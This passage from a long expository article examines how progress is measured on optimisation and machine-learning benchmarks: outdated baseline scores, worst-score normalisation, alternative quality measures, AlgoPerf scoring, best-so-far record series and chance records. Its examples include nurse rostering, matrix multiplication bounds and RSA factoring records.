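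Strict matching can exclude comparable results. For each dataset, Ritzert's system gives the language model the standard task, metric and split, and rejects results that explicitly differ. In the test on ten papers, the raw extraction found 96.1% of the datasets with results, but with some false matches. The compatibility checks removed the false matches but reduced the share found to 62.1%, mostly because they were too strict. A result from a paper that doesn't state its split could presumably still pass, since the system rejects only explicit differences.

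### Old methods with outdated scores

Ritzert compared the many duplicate results in the collection and found that 67.1% of the analysed papers reported at least one result significantly worse than a value that another paper in the collection had already published for the same method.

Among individual results, 16.8% were outdated, or 24.8% if better values from later papers also count. The two-thirds figure is higher because it counts papers with at least one outdated result, and most papers report many results. If 16.8% of results were outdated at random, a paper with only six comparable results would have a 67% chance of including at least one outdated result.

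Ritzert measured the size of the shortfall by comparing it with the distance to the record, the best score that any method has reached on the dataset:

share of the gap closed = |best value in the literature − value in the paper| ÷ |record − value in the paper|

Suppose a paper reports 70% for a GCN, another paper has reported 76%, and the record is 80%. Replacing the lower score with the higher one closes 60% of the 10-point gap to the record. For 38.5% of the outdated scores that Ritzert measured, the replacement closes at least half of the gap. This share ranged from 26.2% on citation-network datasets to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark. On one of that benchmark's datasets, the record is now held by a plain GCN, for which the original paper had reported a much lower score.

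Several of Ritzert's choices could inflate these figures. Two methods with the same name may differ. Where neither paper reports a standard deviation, the analysis treats any difference as significant. It also compares each score with the best of all earlier ones, which may be the best partly by chance, and doesn't correct for the large number of comparisons. The halfway measure can make a small shortfall look large, because for a method one point below the record, half a point is enough to count. But the system misses over a third of the results, and some of these must be better values that would have raised the count.

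The percentages are therefore uncertain, but outdated scores are clearly common. They were less common for the Open Graph Benchmark datasets, whose organisers maintain a public leaderboard where researchers can look up the best values. Copying older methods' scores from the newest paper will often understate those scores and so overstate the progress since. It is safer to collect every score for an old method and apply one rule to the duplicates.

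### Scores that anyone can check

Most of the scores in these collections are self-reported. A reader can confirm that the paper contains the number, but not that the program achieved it. Scheduling scores can be easier to check because researchers can publish the solution itself, and anyone with the roster can recompute its penalty. In his guidelines for experiments, Curtois recommends that researchers provide their rosters "for verification and future use", along with a runnable copy of the program and ideally its source code.

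Entrants in the Integrated Healthcare Timetabling Competition of 2024 had to plan surgery, admissions, rooms and nurses together. The *ihtc2024 problem specification* came with a program that checks solutions. The competition is over, but the organisers' website, IHTC-2024, still lists the lowest cost found for each of 60 instances, with the solution file beside it, and anyone can submit a better solution.

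In August 2026 five entries in the table improved. In *Improved upper bounds for five IHTC-2024 benchmark instances*, Gippini Requeijo (2026) kept the admission days, rooms and operating theatres from the 60 published solutions and used a solver to look for the best assignment of nurses to rooms. Within three minutes per instance, the solver found a provably best assignment for nine of them, and five of these were better than the published ones. The improvements were between 0.075% and 0.125%. On i05, for example, the score fell from 12,760 to 12,744. The official checker confirmed all five scores and found no broken hard rules.

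Public files also let readers catch errors in the table. Gippini Requeijo sent in the solutions on 24 August, and the next day the organisers put all five files on the website but updated only four of the five costs. On 27 August the table still gave 3,318 for the instance m04, although the solution in the linked file had a cost of 3,315. Someone who copied the table would have missed a record that running the checker on the files would have revealed. The table also has no dates or team names, so building a progress curve also requires the change history in the website's public repository.

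A verified score shows that a solution exists, but is weak evidence of how good an algorithm is. Competitors had ten minutes to solve each instance from scratch, whereas Gippini Requeijo started from other teams' finished solutions and improved one part of them, and warns against reading the results as a victory over the finalists. The idea wasn't new either. *A hybrid solution approach for the Integrated Healthcare Timetabling Competition 2024* (Guericke, van der Hulst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same step as the last phase of the program that won third place. The five results therefore belong on a curve of the best known solutions, not on a curve of what an algorithm can do in ten minutes.

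## Dividing by the worst recorded score

A finished record table still can't go straight onto one chart. On a chart of raw penalties, an instance with scores in the thousands would squash the lines of most others along the bottom, so Grace divided by the worst score on each benchmark:

r = s ÷ max(s)

Here s is a penalty and max(s) is the highest penalty ever recorded on the benchmark. The worst roster gets 1, a roster with half its penalty gets 0.5, and a roster with no penalty gets 0. Where higher scores are better, the divisor is the lowest recorded score, so r is 1 for the worst result and larger for better ones.

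### What the division preserves

On the invented benchmark A, the lowest penalty was 60 in 2003 and 50 in 2009, and the ratio fell from 0.6 to 0.5. Both the penalty and the ratio fell by a sixth, and the ratio would have fallen by a sixth with any other divisor. On a logarithmic scale, log r = log s − log max(s), so a different divisor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

The divisor affects the height of a line and, on a linear scale, its slope. Readers compare heights and slopes when several benchmarks share a chart, so the ratio works least well for the comparison Grace wanted to make possible.

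Real scores show how badly such a comparison can mislead. In *A Scatter Search Approach to the Nurse Rostering Problem*, Burke, Curtois and colleagues tested scatter search, which keeps a small set of good rosters and combines them into new ones. They compared it with the constructive method of Brucker and colleagues, which builds a roster a few shifts at a time. The table gives each method's best scores on three instances from Belgian hospitals. The ratio is the height a line would reach if these were the only two results. The last column shows what share of the gap between the constructive method's score and the best known score remained after scatter search.

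| Instance | Constructive method | Scatter search | Best known | Ratio | Share of distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCV-1.8.1 | 323 | 252 | 252 | 0.78 | 0 |
| BCV-3.46.1 | 3,601 | 3,351 | 3,280 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| BCV-A.12.1 | 3,335 | 1,600 | 1,294 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The line for BCV-A.12.1 falls furthest, but scatter search matched the best known roster only on BCV-1.8.1. On the other two instances it covered similar shares of the distance to the best known score, 78% and 85%, although one line falls by 7% and the other by 52%. Scatter search also ran on a faster computer, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

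### How the same rosters get different curves

Suppose that in 2012 a new program scores 200 on benchmark A. The older rosters are as good as before, but the divisor has doubled, so the heights for 2000, 2003, 2006 and 2009 fall from 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. The slope of the line halves, so one bad new result makes the earlier progress look half as fast.

Papers contain many such results, because researchers often disable part of their own program to find out how much it contributes. On ORTEC01, a rostering problem from the planning software company ORTEC, scatter search with a simple improvement step scored 3,377. When Burke and colleagues used random assignment instead of the step that combines rosters, the score rose to 9,848. An earlier program had scored 541, and the best known roster scores 270. The line therefore ends at 0.50 if the worst score in the table is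 541, at 0.08 if it is 3,377, and at 0.03 if it is 9,848. On GPost, where the scores 5 and 13 gave a flat line at 0.38, the same weakened program scored 9,817. Including that score would put the line at 0.0005.

An unavoidable penalty also changes the curve. Suppose that a nurse on benchmark A asks for a day off when the ward needs every nurse, and that refusing the request adds 100 points to every roster's penalty. The scores become 200, 160, 180 and 150, and the line becomes 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75. The programs find the same rosters as before, but the apparent improvement shrinks from 50% to 25%. Real instances contain unavoidable penalties too. On LLR, the lowest possible penalty is 301. This may also be why the line for BCV-3.46.1 barely moves.

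Benchmark C has the opposite problem, because a single rule makes its progress look enormous. Without the 10,000-point penalty for breaking that rule, the scores are 450 and 430, and the line ends at 0.96 instead of 0.04. On the real ORTEC01 instance, breaking such a rule once adds 37 times the total penalty of the best known roster.

Burke and colleagues give such rules "very high weights, such as 10000", so the exact figure means little. With a weight of 1,000 the line for C would end at 0.30, and with 100,000 it would end at 0.004. With any of these weights, the roster that keeps the rule scores better than the one that breaks it. Keeping the rule is perhaps the most important improvement, since a hospital may be unable to use a roster that breaks it. But it is a single step from unacceptable to acceptable, and it appears in the ratio as a 24-fold gain in quality. Plotting the number of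 broken essential rules separately from the rest of the penalty would be clearer, but it requires the rosters themselves, or at least a breakdown of each score.

The last problem arises when a program finds a perfect roster, which has a penalty of zero. On the instance Millar-2Shift-DATA1, the simpler scatter search scored 400 and the stronger version scored 0. A logarithmic chart can't show the second score because zero has no logarithm. The ratio otherwise preserves proportional change, but that change is no longer informative when a score reaches zero, since a fall from 400 to 0 and a fall from 1 to 0 are both improvements of 100%.

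A common fix is to add a constant to every score before taking logarithms, but the result then depends on the constant. With a constant of 1, a fall from 400 to 0 counts as 2.5 times as large as a fall from 10 to 0. With a constant of 100, it counts as 17 times as large.

### Measures that survive a harmless change

The extra 100 points on benchmark A illustrate a problem that optimisation researchers have known about for decades. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, criticised the customary percentage error, which is the distance from the optimum divided by the optimum. If the lowest possible penalty on A is 40, the 2009 roster, with a penalty of 50, is 25% above the optimum. Adding 100 points to every penalty raises the roster to 150 and the optimum to 140, so the same roster is only 7% above the optimum.

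Zemel set out the properties that a proper measure of solution quality should have, which Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarise as three requirements in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. The measure must get smaller as solutions get better, equal zero for an optimal solution, and give the same value to corresponding solutions of equivalent problems. Percentage error and the worst-score ratio both fail the third requirement. The worst-score ratio also fails the second whenever the lowest possible penalty is above zero.

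Two equivalent problems can seem very different in difficulty when solutions are compared with the best possible one. Gutin and colleagues give the example of finding a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. The remaining nodes have no links between them, so finding a small touching set is the same as finding a large set of unlinked nodes. Suppose that a network has 100 nodes, the smallest touching set has 90 and a program finds one with 95. Its touching set is 6% too large, but its unlinked set has 5 nodes, half of the 10 that were possible. Researchers who judge difficulty by such ratios class the first problem as easy and the second as very hard.

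Knowing the optimum isn't enough to avoid this. A measure that uses only the score and the optimum, and doesn't change when a constant is added to both, can depend only on the difference between them. If doubling every weight must also leave the measure unchanged, the size of that difference can't matter either. The measure can then show only whether the solution is optimal, so a more informative one needs a third number.

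One candidate is the score of the worst possible solution. Hassin and Khuller (2001), in *z-Approximations*, point out that a ratio to the optimum may mean little when the worst solution is close to the best. If the worst possible roster scores only 10% higher than the best one, every roster meets a guarantee of being within 10% of the best. Measuring where a solution falls between the worst and the best avoids this problem. However, the worst possible roster repeatedly breaks rules weighted at 10,000, so every roster that a program actually produces would be close to the optimum on this scale.

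Gutin and colleagues instead count how many of the possible solutions are no better than the one found. They give an example with five cities and twelve round trips, whose lengths are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14. A simple method finds the trip of length 7, which is at least as good as eight of the twelve. If every road becomes 20 units longer, every trip becomes 100 units longer. The ratio of the found trip's length to the shortest trip's length then falls from 1.75 to 1.03, but the count stays at eight. Nobody can count this way on ORTEC01, where the number of possible rosters has 347 digits.

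Zemel also proved that suitable measures exist for any class of zero-one problems, in which every decision is a yes or a no, such as whether a nurse works a given shift. These measures are unique up to transformations that preserve order. Any two of them therefore rank solutions in the same order but may give different gaps between them, so these properties alone don't determine whether one fall in a progress curve is twice as large as another.

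### Other divisors and scales

The next table shows several alternatives for benchmark A, using the best score so far in 2000, 2003, 2006 and 2009. The lowest possible penalty is assumed to be 40, and a roster made by hand is assumed to score 70. The third column shows the effect of a later score of 200, and the fourth shows the effect of adding 100 unavoidable points to every roster.

| Measure | As recorded | After a later 200 | With 100 added |
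|---|---|---|---|
| Score ÷ worst score | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.75 |
| Score ÷ first score | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | unchanged | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.75 |
| Percentage above the optimum | 150, 50, 50, 25 | unchanged | 43, 14, 14, 7 |
| Share of the first gap left | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Position between worst and best | 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.33, 0.07, 0.07, 0 | unchanged |
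| Score ÷ handmade roster | 1.43, 0.86, 0.86, 0.71 | unchanged | 1.18, 0.94, 0.94, 0.88 |
| Rank (1 is best) | 4, 2, 2, 1 | unchanged | unchanged |

Dividing by the first recorded score instead of the worst keeps later bad results from changing the divisor, but the curve then depends on how good the first program was and on which result counts as the first. For Musa, the divisor depends on whether one includes the 1984 score that Grace left off the chart. Dividing by the first score also doesn't correct for unavoidable penalties or extreme weights.

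The percentage above the optimum is undefined when the optimum is zero, so it cannot be used for three of the twenty instances on which Burke and colleagues tested scatter search. If the optimum is unknown, one can use the best known score instead, but that score changes over time. On the Ikegami instance the best known penalty fell from 6 to 2, so a program that scored 63 went from 950% above it to 3,050% above it, although its roster had not changed.

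A proven lower bound can replace the optimum, though it may lie far below any achievable value. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986) presents a family of location problems in which the relative gap left by a standard bound approaches 100%. It warns that even a plausible reference value can lead to disputable conclusions.

When the optimum is known, the most informative measure in the table is the share of the first gap left, which equals (score − optimum) ÷ (first score − optimum). On LLR, where the optimum is 301, the fall from 366 to 314 left only a fifth of the gap, although the worst-score ratio of 0.86 makes the progress look modest. The measure is undefined where the first program already found the optimum, because there was no gap to close. It also does not fix the problem with C. If the optimum there were 400, the share left would be 0.003, almost entirely because of the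 one broken rule.

A score's position between worst and best is (score − best) ÷ (worst − best), where best and worst are the best and worst recorded scores. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* to compare eight optimisation algorithms, averaging over ten runs per problem. It suits this comparison because all eight had the same budget and the aim was to find which was best on each problem. It is a poor measure of progress because every line ends at 0, however small the improvement. C falls from 1 to 0, and so would a benchmark whose penalty went from 430 to 429.

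Standardised scores, which measure distance from the average in standard deviations, have a similar fault. If a benchmark has just two different results, they always come out as +1 and −1.

With a handmade roster as the human reference, the table shows programs overtaking it in 2003. The added 100 points change the distances but not that year, so the year is a more reliable finding than the height of the line. The reference is hard to get because somebody has to make a roster by hand under the same rules. Planners also differ in skill, so the year programs overtake the roster depends on who makes it.

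Ranks can handle unavoidable penalties, extreme weights and perfect scores, because they use only the order of the results. But they discard the size of every improvement and depend on which other algorithms are included. Jing and Liu (2024), in *Absolute Ranking*, construct an example with 500 problems on which lower scores are better. Algorithm V scores 1 on 100 of the problems and 99 on the other 400, while algorithm W scores 99 on the 100 and 98 on the 400. When V and W are ranked alongside one weaker algorithm, W wins with an average rank of 1.2 to V's 1.8. After 97 more algorithms join, most of them with scores between 1 and 99, V wins with an average rank of 79.4 to W's 98.2.

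V and W have the same scores in both comparisons, and a standard test finds both results statistically significant. Each result has some logic to it, since W wins more often but V wins by much larger margins, which ranks reflect only when many algorithms are compared. Jing and Liu propose ranking against all possible algorithms, which one would estimate by sampling.

### Averaging the ratios

Drawing one curve for a whole field requires averaging the benchmarks, and with worst-score ratios, a third program's score can decide which of two programs has the better average. Suppose program P has a penalty of 10 on benchmark X and 100 on benchmark Y, while program Q has 20 on X and 50 on Y, so each has half the other's penalty on one benchmark. The table gives their average ratios in three situations.

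| Third program | Average ratio of P | Average ratio of Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Scores 400 on Y | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Scores 80 on X | 0.56 | 0.38 |

If P dates from 2005 and Q from 2010, the averages show no change, a decline or an improvement, depending entirely on where another program failed.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that taking the ordinary average of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. Changing the divisor on one benchmark multiplies every program's geometric mean by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With the geometric mean, P and Q tie in all three situations, at 0.71 in the first and 0.35 in the other two.

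The geometric mean doesn't correct faults in the scores. Between their first and last results, the lines for A, B and C shrink to 0.5, 1 and 0.04 of their starting heights, and the geometric mean of these ratios is 0.27. A later score of 200 on A doesn't change this mean, but removing the broken rule from C raises it to 0.78. The ordinary average of the three final heights is less sensitive to that rule, rising from 0.45 to 0.75 when the rule is removed. A single perfect score distorts the geometric mean even more, because one zero makes the product zero regardless of the other benchmarks.

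### Relative scores in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms (the procedures that adjust a neural network to its data), divides by the best result instead of the worst. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a target on each of eight tasks, using fixed hardware. The scoring divides each time by the fastest entry's time on that task, which gives a ratio of 1 or more. It then finds the fraction of tasks on which an entry is within a given factor of the fastest, and averages this fraction over all factors from 1 to 4. This is equivalent to scoring each task as (4 − ratio) ÷ 3, or zero if the entry misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest, and averaging over the tasks.

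Scores based on the fastest time for each task in a round can rank that round's entries but can't show progress between rounds. Suppose the first round's winner takes 10 hours on each of two tasks, faster than any other entry, and so scores 1. In the next round, the winner takes 5 hours on the first task and 6 on the second, but a specialised algorithm does the second in 4. The winner's ratios to the fastest times are 1 and 1.5, so its score is 0.92. The winning score has fallen although training now takes about half as long.

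Dahl and colleagues recommend measuring progress from year to year by the geometric mean of the best submission's raw training times, which falls from 10 hours to 5.5 in the example. They also ask everyone who reports results to publish the raw times, so that other researchers can make new comparisons. If the competition changes its hardware, the organisers can rerun the most important older entries.

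*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with new graphics processors, new time limits and a ninth task, so raw times from the two rounds are not directly comparable. However, the 13 entries include older ones run again on the new machines. An updated version of the Schedule-Free AdamW algorithm came first, and the version from the earlier competition came third. Their raw times in this round can be compared directly.

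The winner reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. A missed target counts as an infinite time, so the recommended geometric mean over all nine tasks is infinite, much as a perfect roster makes it zero. One could take the mean over only the tasks that both versions completed, but that would ignore the hardest ones.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also tested the effect of making every target 10% easier. One baseline algorithm then reached its target in about 5% of the original time on an ad-click prediction task, but needed about 75% on a language-modelling task. Equal percentage changes in a score can therefore represent very different amounts of work. No choice of divisor corrects for this, and neither does the geometric mean, which treats equal proportional changes as equal.

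### The case for the worst-score ratio

A major advantage of the worst-score ratio is that it can be calculated from the record table alone. Measuring the remaining gap requires a proven optimum, and Burke and colleagues list one for only some of their twenty instances, so a chart of gaps would omit the rest. Methods that fit one common scale to many benchmarks need overlapping results, but most cells in the table were empty. The ratio is also defined whenever at least one program scored above zero, whereas dividing by the best score fails on any benchmark that someone has solved perfectly, because the best score is then zero.

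If the first score isn't zero, dividing by it has these advantages too, and later failures don't change the divisor. It would have been a slightly better choice for Grace's figure. The two methods give the same line unless a later program did worse than the first, as happened on benchmark B. Dividing by the first score would start B's line at 1 instead of 0.8.

The worst-score ratio is a reasonable way to fit many benchmarks on one chart, as long as readers compare proportions only within each line. It is a poor way to compare how steeply two lines fall, and a worse way to average them. Printing the divisor beside each line would solve much of this problem, because readers could multiply by it to recover the original penalties. Where researchers have proved an optimum, as they now have for much of the Nottingham collection, readers could then work out how much of the gap to it each program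 had closed.

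## The best-so-far series and how it can improve without progress

Dividing by the worst score sets the height of a line in Grace's figure. The shape of the line comes from the rule that keeps only the best score reported up to each year. If s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ are the scores on a benchmark in order of date, then after k results the best-so-far series stands at

bₖ = min(s₁, s₂, ..., sₖ)

The best-so-far series is a running minimum, or a running maximum where higher scores are better. On the invented benchmark A, the raw series 100, 60, 80, 50 becomes 100, 60, 60, 50. A new score can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but can never raise it, so the line would only go flat even if every new program were worse than the last.

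### The question it answers

The series is correct as a record of the best result that anyone could have obtained on the benchmark by a given date. The 2006 program scored 80 on A, but the 2003 program still existed, so a planner could still get a roster with a penalty of 60. The newer, worse program makes no difference to this planner, so its score should not change the series.

The answer depends on old methods staying available. If the 2003 team never released its program, nobody else could use it to get a 60 in 2006. The series also leaves out the resources used, such as the 31 hours of computing it took to reach a penalty of 6 on the Ikegami instance.

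With several benchmarks, the best-so-far series can combine scores that no single program achieved. Program P had penalties of 10 on benchmark X and 100 on Y, while Q had 20 and 50. The best-so-far scores are therefore 10, from P, and 50, from Q. A planner can still get both by running P and Q on each problem and keeping the roster with the lower penalty, because anyone can calculate a roster's penalty. This doesn't work for programs that label photographs, because a user who doesn't know the right labels can't tell which program's labels are correct.

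### Matrix multiplication, where every record is a theorem

The series is most trustworthy when the scores are proven bounds. The standard example is multiplying two matrices, tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. A method that needs about n^2.81 operations proves that ω is at most 2.81. This bound does not depend on luck or hardware, and later results cannot make it false.

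The table gives some of the upper bounds. Most come from *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), and the more precise figure for 2024 comes from Alman and Li (2026). The last two columns show how much of the distance from 3 to 2, and from 3 to 9/4, remained.

| Date | Best upper bound on ω | Share of distance to 2 left | Share of distance to 9/4 left |
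|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

OpenAI released the two bounds of autumn 2026, at first for matrices of complex numbers. Other researchers soon re-proved the bound of 9/4 and extended it to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete method. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4, which ends the series. The exponent was formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

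Until then the only proven lower bound on ω was 2, because a method must write down the n² entries of the answer. Alman and Li note that researchers often conjectured that ω was exactly 2. Someone who used 2 as the target in 2024 would have thought that 37% of the distance remained, when the true figure was 16%.

Even this series shows little about how hard each step was. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286, a step too small to see on a chart. It would save about 0.014% of the operations for matrices with a million rows if nothing else changed. François Le Gall, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, said in Quanta Magazine's *new breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become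 very large, not speed on a real computer, and Maier expects no change in practical computing from the new result.

A series of proven bounds can get worse only if somebody finds a mistake in a proof. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in another area of mathematics because of a sign error, but no computer had checked those proofs.

### Records from chance alone

Benchmark scores differ from theorems because most of them contain some luck. To see what luck can do by itself, suppose that n teams test equally good programs, so that their scores are independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. The kth result sets a record if it is the best of the first k. Each of those k results is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/k. Adding up the chances gives

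expected number of records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

Grace's nurse-rostering data covers 16 algorithms. If none were better than any other, the best-so-far series would still contain about 3.4 records on average, which is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16. The first result always counts as a record, so a reader would see about 2.4 improvements. This holds for any distribution of scores, because only their order matters.

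The size of the improvements does depend on the distribution. The next table assumes a bell curve. Its last column gives the result in Grace's units, the average best penalty divided by the average worst, for programs whose penalties average 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Results | Expected records | Expected best, in standard deviations from the average | Approximate end of the worst-score line |
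|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 1.77 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.51 | 0.60 |

The more results a benchmark has, the lower its best-so-far line tends to end. A popular benchmark will therefore seem to show more progress than a neglected one, even if nothing has improved on either. Adjusting for the number of published results doesn't fully correct for this, since a team may privately test many variants and publish only one.

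Some programs vary much more than this. If five teams had each published one of the five runs of Curtois's simple swapping program on ORTEC01, the benchmark's line would end at 8,927 ÷ 20,192 = 0.44 and would show an average of 1.3 improvements after the first result.

The value of a lucky record depends on the task. A lucky roster is as good as any other roster with the same penalty, and the hospital can use it. The best-so-far series is then correct about what was available but misleading about whether algorithms had improved. A lucky score on a test set is worth less, because part of the luck lies in which questions the test happens to contain. For example, if 100 programs would each get 80% right in the long run, their scores on a test of 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With unrelated errors, the best of the 100 would score about 83% on that test but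 about 80% on new questions. Real programs tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always favours the record holder.

### Where the line ends

Each line in Grace's figure ends at the lowest reported score divided by the highest, regardless of the order in which the scores appeared. On benchmark A, the final height is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. If the four programs had appeared in the opposite order, the raw series would have been 50, 80, 60, 100. Performance would have got worse overall, but the line would have been flat at 0.5 from 2000 onwards.

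The final height therefore measures the spread of the scores. It is low if one program did very well or another did very badly, regardless of which came first. The dates determine only where the line starts and when it falls. The drop from start to end is more relevant to progress, but it still has to be compared with the drop expected by chance. If two programs are equally good, the worse result comes first half of the time, and the line then starts at 1 and falls.

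### Shuffling the dates

A simple test is to pair the same scores and dates at random, draw the resulting best-so-far series, and repeat this many times. If the true series looks no better than most of the shuffled ones, the scores give little reason to think that later programs were better. Researchers have to choose the measure for comparing the series in advance, because with several available it is tempting to report the one that looks best.

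Benchmark A's four scores have 24 possible orders, few enough to list in full. The table shows how many of them do at least as well as the true order.

| What one compares | Value in the true order | Orders that do at least as well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final height | 0.5 | 24 | 100% |
| Number of records | 3 | 7 | 29% |
| Drop from first height to last | 0.5 | 6 | 25% |
| Pairs of results in which the later one is better | 5 of 6 | 4 | 17% |

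The final height is useless here because every order gives the same value. A quarter of all random orders would produce the drop from 1 to 0.5, which looks like a halving of the penalty over nine years. Counting pairs uses the most information because it includes the 80 from 2006, which the best-so-far series discards. None of these figures is strong evidence of progress.

Four results can't provide much evidence. Even if each one improves on the last, that order has a one in 24 chance, or about 4%, of arising at random. The chance is 17% with three results and 50% with two. A single benchmark with two results therefore can't pass a reasonable test, but many such benchmarks together can. If each line were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least 8 falls among 10 two-result lines would be about 5%.

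The benchmarks aren't independent, because one algorithm often supplies scores for several of them. A strong algorithm with a late date would produce many falling lines at once. It is better to shuffle the dates among the algorithms and keep each algorithm's scores together. The number of independent pieces of evidence is then closer to the number of algorithms than to the number of benchmarks.

The shuffling test requires the raw series, so readers can't run it if only the best-so-far line is published. The test also can't show why later results are better, because improvements from faster computers or longer runs would pass it as easily as improvements from better algorithms.

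### Records bought with computing time

Factoring shows how much computing time can contribute to a record. RSA numbers, which a security company published as a challenge in 1991, are products of two large prime numbers. Finding the two primes is very hard, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Luck and scoring errors therefore hardly matter, and the record, measured in digits, can only rise.

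The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but Grace found that the computing time used to set a record had also increased about ten-thousandfold since 1990. Grace would have preferred to know how many digits people could factor in a fixed time, but the challenge had no time limit, so the records don't include this.

One can roughly estimate how many digits the extra computing added to the record. In Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, the researcher Emmanuel Thomé estimates that factoring a 260-digit RSA number takes about three times as much computing as factoring a 250-digit one. If every ten digits tripled the work, ten thousand times as much computing would add about 84 digits without any better algorithm. At Grace's rate, the record gained about 110 digits in the two decades. For the smaller numbers of the 1990s, ten more digits more than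 tripled the work, so the extra computing added fewer than 84 digits, but its contribution was probably still large.

Computing is also hard to measure. In 2000, the unit in Grace's data changes from a year on a machine that executes a million instructions per second to a year on a one-gigahertz processor. Grace treated one newer unit as a thousand older ones because that ratio was simple and about right. The curve seems to dip where the units change, which suggests that the newer unit was worth slightly more than a thousand older ones.

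The digit record can also hide an algorithmic advance. A team set the 129-digit record in April 1994 with a method called the quadratic sieve. Two years later another team factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve. According to the announcement reproduced in PrimePages' *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996), the new record took only a fraction of the computer time of the old one. On Grace's chart, this large improvement in method adds only one digit to the record.

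The later history is just as uneven. Scientific American's *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes a factorisation completed at the end of 2009. The record reached 250 digits (829 bits) in February 2020, an average gain of fewer than two digits a year, and then stayed there for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit number, which *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) gives as 862 bits. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits (896 bits), bringing the total gain to 20 digits in 16 days.

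These jumps came from "faster engineering, not a math break", according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors factoring records. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in both factorisations, AI agents were used to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the software ran on idle machines. RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), which means an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once. Placing these results on Grace's chart of computing time would require another conversion, from GPU-years to processor-years.

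The flat stretch before September 2026 is misleading too. Thomé called factoring the 260-digit number "certainly feasible", though not easy. The record did not change at least partly because nobody had finished the computation. A best-so-far series shows the best result anyone has demonstrated, which can be well short of the best that was possible.

The mixture of causes is not a defect for the people who set these records. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that such computations help researchers recommend safe key sizes. An attacker can use any combination of better algorithms, more machines and more time, so their total effect matters for that purpose. The same curve is a poor measure of algorithmic progress because it doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from the other two.

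### Testing whether chance could explain a series

If teams draw results from a fixed distribution at a steady rate, their records follow a recognisable pattern in which each is harder to beat than the one before and the gaps between them tend to lengthen. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) give the example of a record in the top 10% of the distribution, which takes ten more attempts on average to beat. The new record will be around the top 5%, so beating it will take about twenty. They also prove that, over a long series, the waiting time typically grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) from one record to the next.

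They saw nothing like this in their data. The gaps between records in machine learning, and in speedrunning (finishing a video game as fast as possible), were roughly constant or grew slowly. The longest of their machine learning series had 14 record scores, counting the first. If all the programs were equally good, the sum of 1/k shows that it would take about 675,000 results to produce that many records on average. Chance at a steady rate of attempts is therefore not a believable explanation for the long series.

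A growing number of attempts could still produce evenly spaced records. The economist Charles Jones suggested that the number could grow because researchers combine known ideas. N ideas have 2^N possible combinations, so the supply of attempts grows exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that this makes the theory too flexible, since one can fit any improving series by freely choosing the distribution and the rate of attempts. Their objection implies that record dates alone can't show whether programs were getting better or people were just trying more of them.

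### Forecasting from record series

Erdil and Sevilla also tried to predict the next record. They began with speedrunning because its record series are long (1,731 records in 25 categories), and found that the improvements shrink in a regular way. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, taken from Papers with Code up to November 2021. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and the average was below four.

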